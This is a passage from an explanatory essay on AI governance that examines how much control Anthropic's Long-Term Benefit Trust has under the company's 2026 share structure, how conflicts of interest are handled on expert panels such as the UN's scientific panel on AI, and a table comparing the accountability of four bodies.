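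For years outsiders couldn't tell how secure this power was. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic hadn't published the details. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* said only that doing so would take a large majority of stockholders, and that the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found no way in the company's charter to cancel the trust's share without the trust's consent, and inferred that any such power must be in the still-secret trust agreement. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report published in German by Bilanz, made the same complaint four weeks before Anthropic went public.

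Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, explains much more. It describes how the company divides power between several kinds of stock.

| Stock | Who holds it | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Class T | The trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| Class F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other three directors |
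| Class E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters |
| Class A | Investors, including the public | One vote per share on general matters |
| Class N | Mainly business partners | Almost nothing |

The trust's majority on the board is not guaranteed. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, explains that one of the trust's four directors is a "designated" director. If the trust appoints that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, a committee of the company's board can object and send the decision to a vote of employees. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes the employees' stock as a tie-breaker, which is how it would work here. In a serious dispute, the trust is sure of three seats, the founders elect three, and the employees decide the seventh.

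The committee that can object also includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic could appoint her because the trust's power exempts the company from a stock-exchange rule requiring an independent nominating committee.

Anthropic's employees might not side with the trust. Many own shares that would lose value if AI development paused, and OpenAI's staff backed their chief executive in 2023. But some AI company employees have publicly asked for slower development, so employees could also stop the founders from installing someone who would approve everything. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company for as long as they stay, and that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

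The trust has also been slow to use its power. When Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust were now a majority. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and by late October the trust still hadn't filled his seat. This left the trust without a majority for at least five months. Its appointees held three of the six filled seats, and under the charter that loops examined, the chief executive could break a tie.

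The trustees are distinguished, but few are known for work on AI safety. The chair, Neil Shah, worked in global health and was managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Ben Bernanke chaired the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine is an expert on national security. The physicist Chris Stubbs joined in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Such trustees might be good at noticing when executives mislead them, which was the complaint at OpenAI, but they would need independent technical advice to judge whether a new model was safe.

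It is also hard for outsiders to make the trust do its job. The trust is meant to protect the public from a company that puts profit first, but according to Anthropic, those who can enforce its terms are the company itself and groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough.

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation doesn't help the public much either. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit. In a listed company, they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million bought about 24,000 shares. Directors must report to stockholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but they can choose the standards for measuring it.

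Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) think this gives the company wide leeway. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. The law mainly protects directors who choose to give up profit, but it can't make them want to. For example, a board that rejected a very high takeover bid from a buyer it didn't trust would be much safer from angry investors.

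According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's trust will run the company once enough of the founders have left. KSL adds that directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. The trust will therefore be most powerful in the future, although the decisions people worry about may come in the next few years.

### How expert panels deal with conflicts of interest

Charity law barely applies to advisory panels because they have no assets to misuse. Their accountability depends on how they choose their members and what those members have to declare.

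Anyone could apply to join the UN's scientific panel on AI. The Secretary-General recommended members, and the General Assembly appointed them for three years. No more than two can have the same nationality or employer, and none can work for the UN. They serve as individuals rather than representing their governments, and must disclose any financial, professional or personal conflicts of interest. These rules are stricter about companies than those of some earlier bodies. For example, one of the two co-chairs of the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, James Manyika, was a senior vice-president at Google.

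The World Health Organization's response to swine flu shows why disclosure needs to be public. When the WHO declared a pandemic in 2009, governments spent large sums on vaccines and drugs. It kept the names of its emergency committee members secret to protect them from outside pressure. The next year, a BMJ investigation found that several scientists who had helped write the WHO's earlier guidance on flu drugs had also been paid by the drugs' makers. The WHO then released the committee members' names and interests. A later review found no evidence of wrongdoing, but by then many people believed that drug companies had invented the pandemic.

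Disclosing a conflict of interest can also backfire. In an experiment published in 2005 by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, volunteers guessed how much money was in a jar of coins, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the volunteer guessed too high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated even more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The volunteers didn't correct for it enough. The experiment was very different from a scientific panel, whose members have reputations to protect and colleagues who can contradict them. Still, the result is a good reason for members with a direct financial interest to sit out the decision as well as declare the interest.

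Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in AI, because so many of the people who understand it have worked for an AI company or taken money from a donor with strong views. A panel that excluded them all would lose much of the expertise it needs. A workable compromise would be to bar anyone who owns shares in an AI company from writing about rules for that company, and to publish everyone's research grants. Grants don't make researchers rich, but they can still affect their judgement. Someone whose laboratory gets most of its budget from Coefficient Giving has a reason not to dismiss the risks that funder worries about, and someone funded by Google has a reason not to exaggerate them.

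The table compares the four bodies.

| | Effective Ventures UK in 2022 | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses its members | Existing trustees | Existing directors | Existing trustees | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Who can act against it | The Charity Commission | The attorneys general of Delaware and California | Anthropic and some stockholders | The General Assembly |
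| What it must publish | Annual accounts | An annual tax return | Very little, though Anthropic's own filings describe it | An annual report |
| Main conflict of interest | Two trustees worked with a major donor | Most directors also sit on the company's board | The company it oversees helps to enforce its terms | Members may have ties to AI companies or donors |
| Required outside check on results | None | None | None | None |

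The bottom row is the same for all four and would be the hardest to change. Researchers can test whether a charity's bednets reduce malaria deaths, but if someone pays for work on an AI treaty and no catastrophe follows, nobody can tell whether the work helped.

Smaller claims are easier to check. A foundation could write down what it expects a grant to achieve in two years, and pay someone it doesn't otherwise fund to compare that with the results. Another laboratory could try to repeat a grantee's experiment on how inspectors might monitor chips. The UN panel could ask outsiders to review its first reports and publish a list of the predictions that turned out wrong.
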